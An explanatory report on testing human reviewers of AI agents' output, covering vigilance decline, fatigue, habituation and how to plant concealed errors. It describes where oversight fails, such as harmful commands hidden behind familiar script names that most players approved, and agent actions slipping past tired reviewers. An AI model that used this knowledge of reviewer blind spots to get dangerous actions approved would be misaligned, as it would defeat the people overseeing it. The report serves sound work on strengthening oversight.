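During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for submarines missed more of them the longer they watched, despite their training and obvious motivation. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the experiment that followed. People watched a pointer that moved one step round a blank dial each second, and reported when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or on 1% of its movements.

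After the first half hour, people missed many more skips, and they did no better for the rest of the two-hour session. A 30-minute break restored their performance completely. A telephone message halfway through encouraging them to try harder also helped. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) attributes this improvement to the interruption rather than the encouragement, and reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

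*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A ten-minute test, like the face-matching study described earlier, would miss much of the decline.

### Ability, willingness and lapses

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether people in these experiments become worse at recognising targets (a loss of sensitivity) or less willing to report them (a change in criterion). That year, two teams applied signal detection theory, and one found a change in criterion while the other found a loss of sensitivity. By the late 1970s, the evidence suggested that sensitivity fell only when items came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis by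 See and colleagues, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, found that the loss was much more widespread. Across 138 conditions from 42 studies, sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 times the random variation in people's scores.

Some of that loss may not be real, because many of these experiments produce almost no false alarms. Suppose a reviewer starts with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which gives a d′ of 3.61. Then only the criterion moves, and the catch rate falls to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. If each half of the session contains 200 good items, the tester should expect two false alarms in the first half and probably none in the second. A common correction counts zero as half a false alarm, a rate of 0.25%, which gives a d′ of 3.33 for the second half, so the tester would report a loss of ability that had not happened.

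People can also stop paying attention altogether for a while, which researchers call a lapse. In an approval queue, a reviewer who lapses may click "approve" without taking in the item. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes in 99 young adults. But *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people, points to the criterion and lapses as the general causes. Klein and Feltmate think losses of sensitivity shouldn't be ruled out for every task.

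There are several theories about why this happens. One is that constant monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention. Another is that the task demands too little, so the mind wanders. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025) cites evidence from a large military sample linking the two. A third is that people start out expecting too many targets and object less often as they learn how rare targets are. A reanalysis of 30 older studies strongly supported this last theory. Klein and Feltmate see some truth in each theory but doubt that any one will explain everything.

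If expectations cause part of the decline, a test that starts with inexperienced reviewers will mix the effects of learning the base rate with those of losing attention, which is another reason to let them practise at the real base rate first. The test should also give only the feedback that the job gives. In an 18-minute experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, the standardised loss of sensitivity was 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it.

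### Reviewers who set their own pace

The largest study of experts at work did not find that they missed more as a session went on. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues followed 360 specialists who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they caught did not change significantly over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

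These results rule out a collapse in detection but not a moderate decline. Extended over 200 cases, the study's 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of detecting a cancer runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3%. The readers' false-alarm rate fell over the first session of a working day, from 4.7% in the first 30 cases to 3.5% after the 90th. If the only change was that they became less willing to flag cases, a catch rate of 80% would have slipped to about 76%, which the study could easily have missed. A Norwegian study did find a small drop in detection. Over the first 100 cases, its 148 radiologists found 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms.

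Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest several reasons why mammography differs from radar. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, whereas Mackworth's pointer moved on after a second. Readers also choose when to take breaks, and they may care more about finding a cancer than volunteers care about watching a clock.

Workload seems to matter too. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 airport screeners could work for up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes. They caught about the same share of the fake threats inserted into their X-ray images as colleagues who stopped after 20 minutes. Detection showed little sign of declining over time at low and medium workloads, but it did decline when the bags came quickly.

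Most reviewers of AI output are more like the radiologists than the radar operators, because a permission prompt waits for an answer and finished code stays on the screen. Someone watching an agent's actions scroll past is closer to the radar operator, because a dangerous action may be over before they look up. Even self-paced reviewers could perform worse over time when the queue is long. The invented team has 26 seconds per item on its peak day, which may be the kind of load that affected the baggage screeners. In Anthropic's experiment, participants refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late in it, though the two figures come from different people.

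### Long and busy shifts

*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) examines 643 errors by specialists in brain and spine scans at an American hospital. The hospital's quality checks found 1.34 errors per thousand scans on shifts with 19 or fewer scans, and 3.03 per thousand on shifts with 67 to 90. The paper describes the second rate as "226% higher", but it is 2.26 times the first, or 126% higher.

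The true difference could be larger or smaller. The researchers chose the cut-off points that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate differences. They did not adjust for the length of the shift or the difficulty of the scans. Busy shifts may contain more simple scans, and if so, the gap would be wider for scans of equal difficulty. The quality checks also caught only a fraction of all errors. The rate fell to 2.07 on shifts with 91 or more scans, but there were too few such shifts to draw a conclusion.

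A larger dataset seems to show the same pattern, but its volume figures are misleading. *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* covers 2.9 million examinations by radiologists who work remotely, with 4,294 major errors (0.15%). Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. But a longer list of examinations gives more chances for an error. If every examination were equally likely to contain one, the average for shifts with errors would be the overall average plus the variance divided by that average:

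67.6 + 60.24² ÷ 67.6 ≈ 121

The actual figure of 119 is therefore about what we would expect if volume had no effect on the error rate per examination.

The errors came an average of nine hours into the shift and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. This timing is more suggestive of tiredness, unless radiologists also read most of their examinations in those hours. Errors also tended to increase after more consecutive days of work, but this trend was not statistically significant (P = 0.089).

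Results from night work are also hard to interpret. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites rates of major errors on MRI scans and scans of blood vessels of 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. But in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, emergency reports needed no more corrections at night than by day. Radiologists there wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and had 24 hours of rest before a night shift. A lighter workload can hide the effect of tiredness, so a test for it has to keep the pace the same early and late in the shift.

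### Approving more of an agent's code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of habituation among reviewers of AI output. It examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's shared code, that AI agents submitted to public software projects in 2025. The data cover seven months and 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten of these requests. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

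| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The change is smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, where approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less approving.

Approval of the agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient about all code. The agents' later pull requests were also no shorter than the earlier ones.

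Approval may instead have risen because the agents' code got better. The agents' makers updated them during 2025, and better code would raise approval of agents' work without raising approval of people's. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also wrote fewer comments (the 22% fall in the table). But good code needs few comments even from a careful reviewer, and reviewers have less reason to comment on changes they approve.

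Yu and colleagues also found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's own experience than to the calendar date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But the two are hard to separate, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes and half of the reviewers had 17 or fewer reviews. Some reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, in which case the agent's code would have improved as they gained experience.

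The median time between a pull request's arrival and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that time was probably spent in the queue, so the increase does not show whether people read more or less carefully. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and that approving more of it would be rational if it had improved. Their data are consistent with habituation but do not establish it. Planted errors could settle whether reviewers had become less careful, since missing a known fault is a mistake however good the rest of the code is.

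Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, describes habituation in people who are asked to approve an agent's actions again and again. He says they do a good job at first, then "an okay job", and soon a poor one. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compares them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones. He offers this as an opinion and gives no measurements.

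### When sending more items to a person lets more danger through

If reviewers get worse with every item, checking everything could be less safe than checking a selection. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. An automated guard gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score, allows the low-scoring ones and sends the others to a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action depends on how many items they have already reviewed:

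r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of items reviewed so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can review before their reliability starts to fall. The slope s is the reliability lost with each further item, and r_min is the lowest reliability can go. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 then stops all dangerous actions in the first 25 items, half after 50, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

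Turan applied this to 125 actions, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or blocking. The result for a capacity of 25 was:

| Setting | Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Share of dangerous actions that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Safest setting | 64% | 42% |
| Everything reviewed | 100% | 57% |

When the guard sends fewer actions to the reviewer, it lets some dangerous ones through itself. Sending more wears the reviewer down before some of the dangerous ones arrive, so the safest setting balances the two risks.

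Turan assumed the shape and size of the decline without human data, and says the result follows directly from that assumption. The English radiologists read 200 cases with no measurable fall in detection, which is evidence that the decline is not this steep in every job. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If reviewers start with a low detection rate and barely decline, sending them everything may still be the safest policy, even if it achieves little.

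The order of the actions also matters. If every action went to the reviewer and the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the queue, the formula would give a miss rate of about 52%. The reported rate is 57%, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late. A team that wants to use the model should therefore measure how its own reviewers' catch rate changes with the number of items they have already seen.

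### Placing errors early, in the middle and late

Test sessions should last at least as long as real ones. The invented team's reviewers work 1.5 hours without a break on a typical day and three hours on the peak day. At 300 items in six hours, they review about 75 in a typical session.

The team should divide each session into thirds and randomly assign each planted error to one of them. Over the test, each error should appear in all three positions, with different reviewers. Otherwise, missing a few hard errors near the end could look like fatigue. The English screening study used a similar check. In half of the trial it drew on, the second reader worked through the cases in reverse order, so the same case came early for one reader and late for the other. Recalls fell over the session for both readers.

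Planting an error in each third of every session would make errors far too common. *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes an experiment in which people watching simulated security cameras missed about 45% of threats when there were only two in two hours, and 25% when there were more. For the invented team, even one planted error per session would raise the share of bad items from 0.5% to about 1.8%. Planting an error in only one session in three, on average, would keep it just under 1%. Choosing those sessions at random would stop reviewers from learning when to expect an error.

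For each planted error, the log should show the number of items and minutes since the reviewer's last break, and the hours since the shift began. Taylor Phillips and colleagues counted 20 minutes without a decision as a break and found that other definitions gave similar results. Their readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day, but 4.7% at the start of a session when sessions could also start after shorter breaks. The first items after lunch are therefore not quite the same as the first items of the morning.

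Suppose the team's catch rate falls from 85% in the early third to 74% in the late third. A 30-minute test would have given 85% and missed the decline. As in the earlier examples, comparing the false-alarm rates in the two thirds shows whether reviewers have only become less willing to object or are recognising fewer faults, perhaps because they are not reading some items.

To measure tiredness, a team should test the same reviewers in the first and last hours of a shift, and on the first and last days of a run of shifts. The sessions must match in pace and item difficulty, and different reviewers should get the sets of items in different orders. Major errors in the remote radiologists' records peaked after the tenth hour, so a team whose reviewers work overtime should test them during overtime.

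Measuring habituation requires repeat tests months apart. The team could test reviewers soon after they start, then three and six months later, which would cover about the same period as the pull-request study. Each round needs new errors of the same difficulty. The team can check that the difficulty matches by preparing several sets of errors and varying which reviewers see which set first. The good items should come from the same version of the agent in every round, so that the team doesn't mistake an improvement in the agent's work for a change in the reviewers. Some newly hired reviewers should also take each later round. If they do as well as the first group did at the start, a fall in the experienced reviewers' scores is unlikely to be due to harder items.

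Testing too often could prevent the habituation the team wants to measure, because every error a reviewer catches reminds them that errors exist. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who trained with frequent targets detected more in later sessions, however frequent targets were in those sessions. An intensive first round might therefore delay habituation.

Reviewers' skills may also fade over the same months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from earlier research on automation that long use of AI agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. A short quiet test alongside each loaded one can help separate skill loss from habituation. If reviewers still find the errors when they have ample time and know that errors are common, they have kept the skill but stopped using it at work. If their quiet-test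 scores have also fallen, they have probably lost some of the skill.

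## Choosing and concealing planted errors

Testing reviewers at a realistic pace, base rate and session length requires bad items that the tester knows about and the reviewers do not. Which errors are planted greatly affects the result, because people catch some kinds several times as often as others. Concealment matters too, because a reviewer who recognises a planted error as a test is no longer doing the normal job. Much of the evidence on concealment comes from airports, which were already planting fake threats in baggage images in 2000. The evidence on which errors people miss comes mainly from studies of people checking AI output, and laboratory search tasks show how planted errors can change what people notice.

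### Fake threats in airport baggage

Threat image projection is software that adds a stored picture of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Airports generally do this to 1% to 4% of bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these fakes, which 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years.

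A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it has added a fake. If so, the screener examines the image again without the fake. If not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. A screener who fails to respond to a fake within a set time gets a message about the miss, according to Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. In an early American version, a miss also stopped the conveyor belt, and the message told the screener to search the bag, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

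Airports measure screeners' performance by the share of fakes they find. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who fall below a minimum score to take extra training and pass a test before they return to the X-ray screen. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes, so a screener who scores 90% won't necessarily find 90% of real threats. The scores also leave out false alarms. The machines recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and many of those contained a bottle of liquid or a laptop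 rather than a suspected weapon.

Some fakes are easier to find than real threats because they look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. About a quarter had visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. A similar share showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for fakes placed on loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. The screeners had an hour's instruction in what to look for, so they probably noticed more flaws than they would at work.

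Airports can avoid most of these flaws by preparing and checking complete images of bags with threats inside. They can also mix in prepared images of harmless bags to measure false alarms. This works only where the screener cannot see the actual bag. Reviewers of AI output have no physical bag to compare with the screen, so a team can prepare complete items for them in the same way.

### How the kind of error changes the result

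In the covert tests, the difficulty of the hidden item mattered more than the screener's score. Based on the published coefficients, a screener with an average score had about an 82% chance of finding a gun in the easiest grade of test and about a 35% chance in the hardest. The airport staff reassessed the difficulty after each test, so knowing the outcome may have influenced their grades and exaggerated this gap.

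Studies of AI output show differences just as large. Dissanayake and colleagues planted six silent defects, faults that pass the automatic checks. The fix rate was 28 out of 71 overall, as noted earlier, but ranged from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12 for individual defects.

| What the code had to do | Silent defect | What would expose it | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | One class starting exactly as another ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
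| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | One person in two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same tag in capitals and small letters | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
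| Total a member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

With only about twelve people per defect, each rate is uncertain. By the Wilson formula given earlier, the 95% interval is about 1% to 35% for the class times and 47% to 91% for the refunds, so the difference between them is unlikely to be chance. These participants would look almost useless as reviewers in a test that used only the first defect, and fairly good in one that used only the last.

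Participants' confidence gave little indication of which defects they were missing. It averaged around 4 out of 5 for every task, even the one where only one person fixed the defect. Participants went beyond the required automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but produced evidence of the defect through targeted checks in only 35.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, planted eight defects in a plan and a finished data analysis, and presented both as the work of an AI agent. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to improve the plan and criticise the analysis without using AI. Five of the defects were visible in the text, such as excluding everyone who had not used a product from a study of who was adopting it. These five were raised by 14, 12, 12, 8 and 5 participants. To find the other three, participants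 had to compare a claim with the code or the figures. Three people raised one of these, and nobody raised the other two. In one of the two that everyone missed, the written interpretation left out the analysis's finding that there was practically no relationship between the things it compared.

Participants caught 51% of the defects visible in the text and 5% of those that required a comparison. The contrast is slightly unfair, because the five visible defects appeared in both documents and the other three only in the analysis. If we count only what participants raised about the analysis, the rates are 28% and 5%, which is still a large gap. The sample was small and came from one company, and the researchers did not report how often participants objected to things that were fine.

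The browser game described earlier provides far more data, on shorter items. Scalex.dev reports that, across 409,000 decisions, players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on a computer, and 52.5% of harmful commands hidden behind familiar script names. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which normally produces a report on a program's size but in the game also sent data to an outside address. Although the script's contents appeared just above the prompt, 64.7% of players approved the command.

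These rates are a poor guide to how developers perform at work. About a third of the commands were threats, the players had chosen to take part, and they were racing a clock that kept running when a mistake froze the game. The difference in miss rates between the two kinds of command is more informative, because players faced both under the same conditions. If 80% of the errors in a test were obviously destructive commands and 20% were hidden behind script names, players with these miss rates would catch about 80% of the errors, compared with about 56% if the proportions were reversed.

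### How planted errors change what reviewers notice

A planted error can change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because people who find one error may look harder for the next. In the coding study, each participant also saw defects that made the automatic checks fail visibly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

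This suggests that the extra alertness fades quickly, but the 11 cases came from only six people. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so 50% is a modest improvement, but fading alertness alone would not explain a rate as far below 39% as 9%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but with so few people it could still be largely chance. A tester should at least log what came before each planted error, and should not let planted errors follow obvious failures more often than real errors do.

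Learning the results seems to have had a more lasting effect. Participants saw the results for their first three solutions before starting the second three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant thought there might be "a trap in the questions" and began checking more thoroughly. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

Planted errors can also change which faults people look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, Becker and colleagues asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. Some students saw 50 extra displays, scattered among the others, that all contained a T. After each extra display, a red circle appeared around the T. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

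In a second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O. When every extra display contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other, which now appeared in 7.5% of displays instead of 10%. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted more often, which may explain this result. They did not examine more shapes in total.

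The fourth experiment tested whether the improvement depended on feedback. One letter appeared in 80% of the extra displays and the other in 20%, and about half of the participants received no feedback. Detection of the common letter in ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the rare letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. The improvement was not significantly smaller without feedback, so withholding feedback on planted errors does not prevent them from affecting reviewers.

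The catch rate for planted errors can therefore overstate how well reviewers catch other kinds of error. In the fourth experiment, people found the commonly planted letter 79% of the time and the other letter 70% of the time. The planting had raised the first figure by about eight points.

It is unclear how far these results apply to AI output. Ts and Os look almost nothing alike, while two dangerous commands may share many warning signs. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, planting some pictures of knives and guns helped people find different ones. The extra displays in the first experiment also raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, so a team that plants one error in every 200 items should expect a smaller effect. Some teams may plant errors for this effect, to keep reviewers alert, but a team running a test needs to keep it small or measure it.

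### Finding and grading real faults

The planted errors should come from real incidents, found in the organisation's own records and in published accounts of what agents have done elsewhere. Both sources contain mainly errors that somebody noticed. Suppose half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The true catch rate is 60%. But three-quarters of the errors they catch are easy, so a test built from past catches would give a catch rate of 75%. A test built from past misses would give about 38%.

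The random sample that experts check in depth to estimate the base rate is a better guide to the mix of errors, because it includes both those that reviewers caught and those they missed. It will usually contain too few errors to use on their own, so the team can take the proportions from this sample and the individual faults from incident records. The planted errors are poorly chosen if their mix is very different from the sample's, or if they include conspicuous errors that experienced reviewers say the agent would never make.

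The next step is to grade each fault separately by severity (the harm it would cause if approved) and visibility (what a reviewer has to do to see it). Both grades are needed because severe faults are not all equally visible. Deleting a whole disk and sending a company's passwords to a stranger are both severe, but players of the browser game missed commands that sent data out or ran hidden code about three times as often as obviously destructive ones.

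With these grades, the team can correct for a planted set whose mix differs from that of real errors:

overall catch rate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

Here w is the share of real errors in each grade, and h is the catch rate for that grade. The invented team might get these results:

| What the reviewer must do to see the fault | Share of planted errors | Share of real errors | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
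| Read the command | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Open a file that is one click away | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Run something or compare two sources | 10% | 20% | 20% |

Reviewers catch 77% of the planted errors, but the catch rate is 64% when the results are reweighted to match the real mix of errors. The same method works for severity, but the team should also report the catch rate for catastrophic errors separately, because a good average can hide a poor result for them.

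If the planted set leaves out a kind of error, no calculation can show how often reviewers catch that kind. Suppose it makes up 20% of real errors and reviewers catch 80% of the rest. The overall catch rate could then be anywhere from 64%, if reviewers catch none of the missing kind, to 84%, if they catch all of it.

Expert opinion and small pilots are not enough to establish how visible a fault is. Dissanayake and colleagues ran a six-person pilot, but only found out in the main study how widely their defects differed in visibility. If each pilot participant met two silent defects, as in the main study, only about two people faced each one. A test team should therefore revise its visibility grades as results come in. The grading has failed if catch rates vary as much within a grade as between grades, or if reviewers catch the supposedly hidden faults more often than the obvious ones. People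 regrading a fault should judge it by what a reviewer has to do to see it, without knowing who caught it.

### Confirming that each item is bad

Some apparent errors are not errors. One command in the browser game displayed a developer's `.zshrc` file, which holds personal settings for the command line. Some developers keep passwords there, but others keep nothing secret. The game treated the command as a threat, and 45.9% of players approved it, but those whose own file contained no secrets had a reasonable case for doing so.

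At least two experts should judge each planted item separately, with full access to the project and the agent's instructions. The planted items should be unlabeled and mixed with harmless ones, because experts who know that every item is supposed to be bad will tend to agree that it is. If the experts disagree about an item, it should go in a separate group of borderline cases that doesn't count toward the catch rate.

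The harmless items need the same check. Players blocked 59% of requests to fetch software packages from a company's internal server. The game's developer counted these requests as safe, but if experts would also have blocked some of them, blocking those was not a false alarm.

The results often show which items are wrongly labelled. Reviewers who do well on the rest of the set should catch a real error more often than those who do badly. If the best reviewers approve an item labelled as an error and the weakest object to it, the label is probably wrong or the item is ambiguous. A reviewer's reason for approving the item can settle the matter if the experts find it sound.

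### Making planted items look genuine

The safest way to match the style of genuine items is to start with a recent one from the same agent and change as little as possible. Everything the reviewer can open must be consistent with the change. If a planted command runs a script, the script must exist, and the agent's earlier messages must give a plausible reason for running it.

Clues can also lie outside the item. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked nine screeners whether noises or short delays gave the fakes away, and all nine said no. A review queue could easily contain such clues, such as a missing session number or planted items that always arrive on the hour.

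To check for clues, the team can show outsiders pairs of bad items, one planted and one genuine, and ask which is planted. Both must be bad, or people could pick out the planted item by finding its fault. Without clues, people should be right about half the time. They would get 60 or more of 100 independent guesses right by luck only about 3% of the time, so a score that high suggests a clue. This check may miss clues that people respond to without being aware of them, a limit that Riz à Porta and colleagues acknowledge in their own ratings.

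Someone other than the test's designer should approve the finished test items. In the United Kingdom, the defence technology company QinetiQ creates the set of items used to make fake threats for cabin baggage. When another company builds an image library from them, QinetiQ reviews the images for quality and consistency on behalf of the regulators, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

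If planted errors are poorly concealed, reviewers may reject them much faster than real errors of the same grade, or reject them without being able to name the fault. The team should therefore record whether each written reason identifies the planted fault. If reviewers have learned to recognize planted items by signs other than the fault, their catch rate will not measure how well they catch real errors, and looking for those signs may distract them from real errors.

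### Making sure that approval does no harm

Many reviewers will approve planted errors, so approving one must have no real effect. For a permission prompt, the team can change only the displayed text, as Anthropic did. For planted code, the team needs a different safeguard, such as blocking the approved change from entering the real project. In both cases, the reviewer should then see a believable result, because a command that produces nothing would reveal the test.

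If the planted text replaces a genuine request, somebody still has to review that request. Airport screeners examine the bag again once the machine removes the fake item from the image. Doing the same in an approval queue would reveal the test to the reviewer, so a team that wants to keep it secret could send the genuine request to another reviewer.

Before the trial, the team should approve every planted item on an isolated copy of the system and look for deleted files, sent messages and attempts to reach the internet. Any of these means the safeguard has failed. During the trial, the number of planted items the system intercepts should match the number reviewers approve. If it is lower, one may have got through, and the team should stop the trial until it finds the item.

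Feedback can also do harm by giving false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the machine tells them it contains no fake. Similarly, a reviewer who objects to a real command might withdraw the objection after learning that the command was not a test. If the team gives immediate feedback, it should check whether reviewers withdraw more objections after these messages, or approve the next few items unusually quickly.

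### Holding some errors back and retiring others

The team should keep part of the set out of routine use. This held-out part needs new examples of familiar faults, to check whether reviewers have memorised particular items, and kinds of fault the team has never planted before, to check whether reviewers have become better only at finding the planted kinds, as happened with the Ts and Os.

Suppose the catch rate for routine planted errors rises from 76% to 88% over six months. If the rate rises by a similar amount for held-out items with familiar faults and for those with unfamiliar faults, reviewers have probably improved. If it stays at 76% for both, they have probably learned to recognize the routine items. If it rises only for new examples of familiar faults, they have improved at finding those faults but not others. The comparison requires items of equal difficulty, and each held-out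 item can be used only once per reviewer.

In the airport study, the average hit rate on fakes rose over the four years. Without such a comparison, Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had got to know the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. An average screener saw about 690 fakes a year from two libraries of about 1,000 images, with four images of each item. If the libraries held different items, a screener would have seen each item once or twice a year. Some items could have become familiar over four years, but that doesn't establish that familiarity caused the rise.

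Planted errors are harder to conceal in a review team of five, because one conversation over lunch can expose an item to everyone. The team should retire an item for good once anyone learns that it was planted, and after a fixed number of appearances even if nobody does. If the team waits too long, reviewers will catch the item more often and more quickly each time it appears. When people who have never seen an item start catching it unusually often, a colleague may have told them about it.

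Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images first when the average hit rate approaches 90%. This helps distinguish the best screeners from the rest, who would also score well on an easy test. A team that wants to estimate its catch rate for real errors should not follow this advice unless it corrects for the change in difficulty. If it keeps removing the errors that reviewers catch most easily, the measured catch rate will fall below the true one.

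## Running the trial and deciding how many planted errors it needs

Once the planted errors are ready, the team can measure how far its catch rate falls under load. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends comparing what people catch at the pace of the real job with the answers they reach with enough time and resources. This trial makes that comparison at four levels of load, with the same reviewers at each. Much of the evidence on how to run it comes from forensic laboratories, which hide test cases among real ones, and from laboratory search tasks.

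### Four levels of load

The invented team has only five reviewers, so suppose five people who do the same job in another office join the trial. Each of the ten reviewers works at every level.

| Level | Items per shift | Length | Planted errors per reviewer | Share of items planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 40 in all, no time limit | Half a shift | 20 | 50% |
| Typical | 300 | 7 shifts | 20 | About 1% |
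| Busy | 390 | 5 shifts | 20 | About 1% |
| Peak | 675 | 3 shifts | 20 | About 1% |

The three loaded levels use the breaks, interruptions and difficulty of objecting from the load profile. The quiet level differs from a typical day in pace, length and base rate, so comparing the two shows how much a quiet test overstates the catch rate, but not which of these differences is responsible. The loaded levels have the same mix of items, so differences in catch rate between them come from the load.

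Overloading reviewers on the live queue would let real dangerous actions through. The loaded levels should therefore use copies of recent items, shown on a screen that looks like the live queue. The items should come from projects the reviewers don't know and include the project files as they stood at the time. Other staff have to cover the live queue during the trial. With 10 reviewers working about 15.5 shifts each, the trial takes about 155 reviewer-shifts.

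About 0.5% of the copied items already contain natural errors, and the planted errors raise the base rate to about 1.5%. If the trend in the 2005 luggage study holds, tripling the base rate would raise the catch rate by about six percentage points, so the loaded results will probably overstate the catch rate slightly. Planting half as many errors per shift would reduce this problem but double the number of shifts needed.

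*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) recommends using equal numbers of the two kinds of item, because this makes it easier to separate skill from readiness to object. The quiet level does this, but the loaded levels can't, because they are partly meant to test how reviewers handle rare errors.

Reviewers take the levels in one of four orders. Across the four orders, each level appears once in each position and immediately follows each of the others once.

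| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Quiet | Typical | Peak | Busy |
| B | Typical | Busy | Quiet | Peak |
| C | Busy | Peak | Typical | Quiet |
| D | Peak | Quiet | Busy | Typical |

With ten reviewers, three take each of two orders and two take each of the other two. Haste can carry over from one level to the next, as it did when Swaroop and colleagues removed the clock from their puzzles. Starting everyone on the quiet level would prevent haste from carrying over into it, but everyone would then have had practice before the loaded levels, which could hide part of the gap. A few days of ordinary work between levels should reduce the carry-over. The team can also check whether reviewers who took the quiet level first did better on it than those who took it later. If they did, their scores are the better measure of what people can do with ample time.

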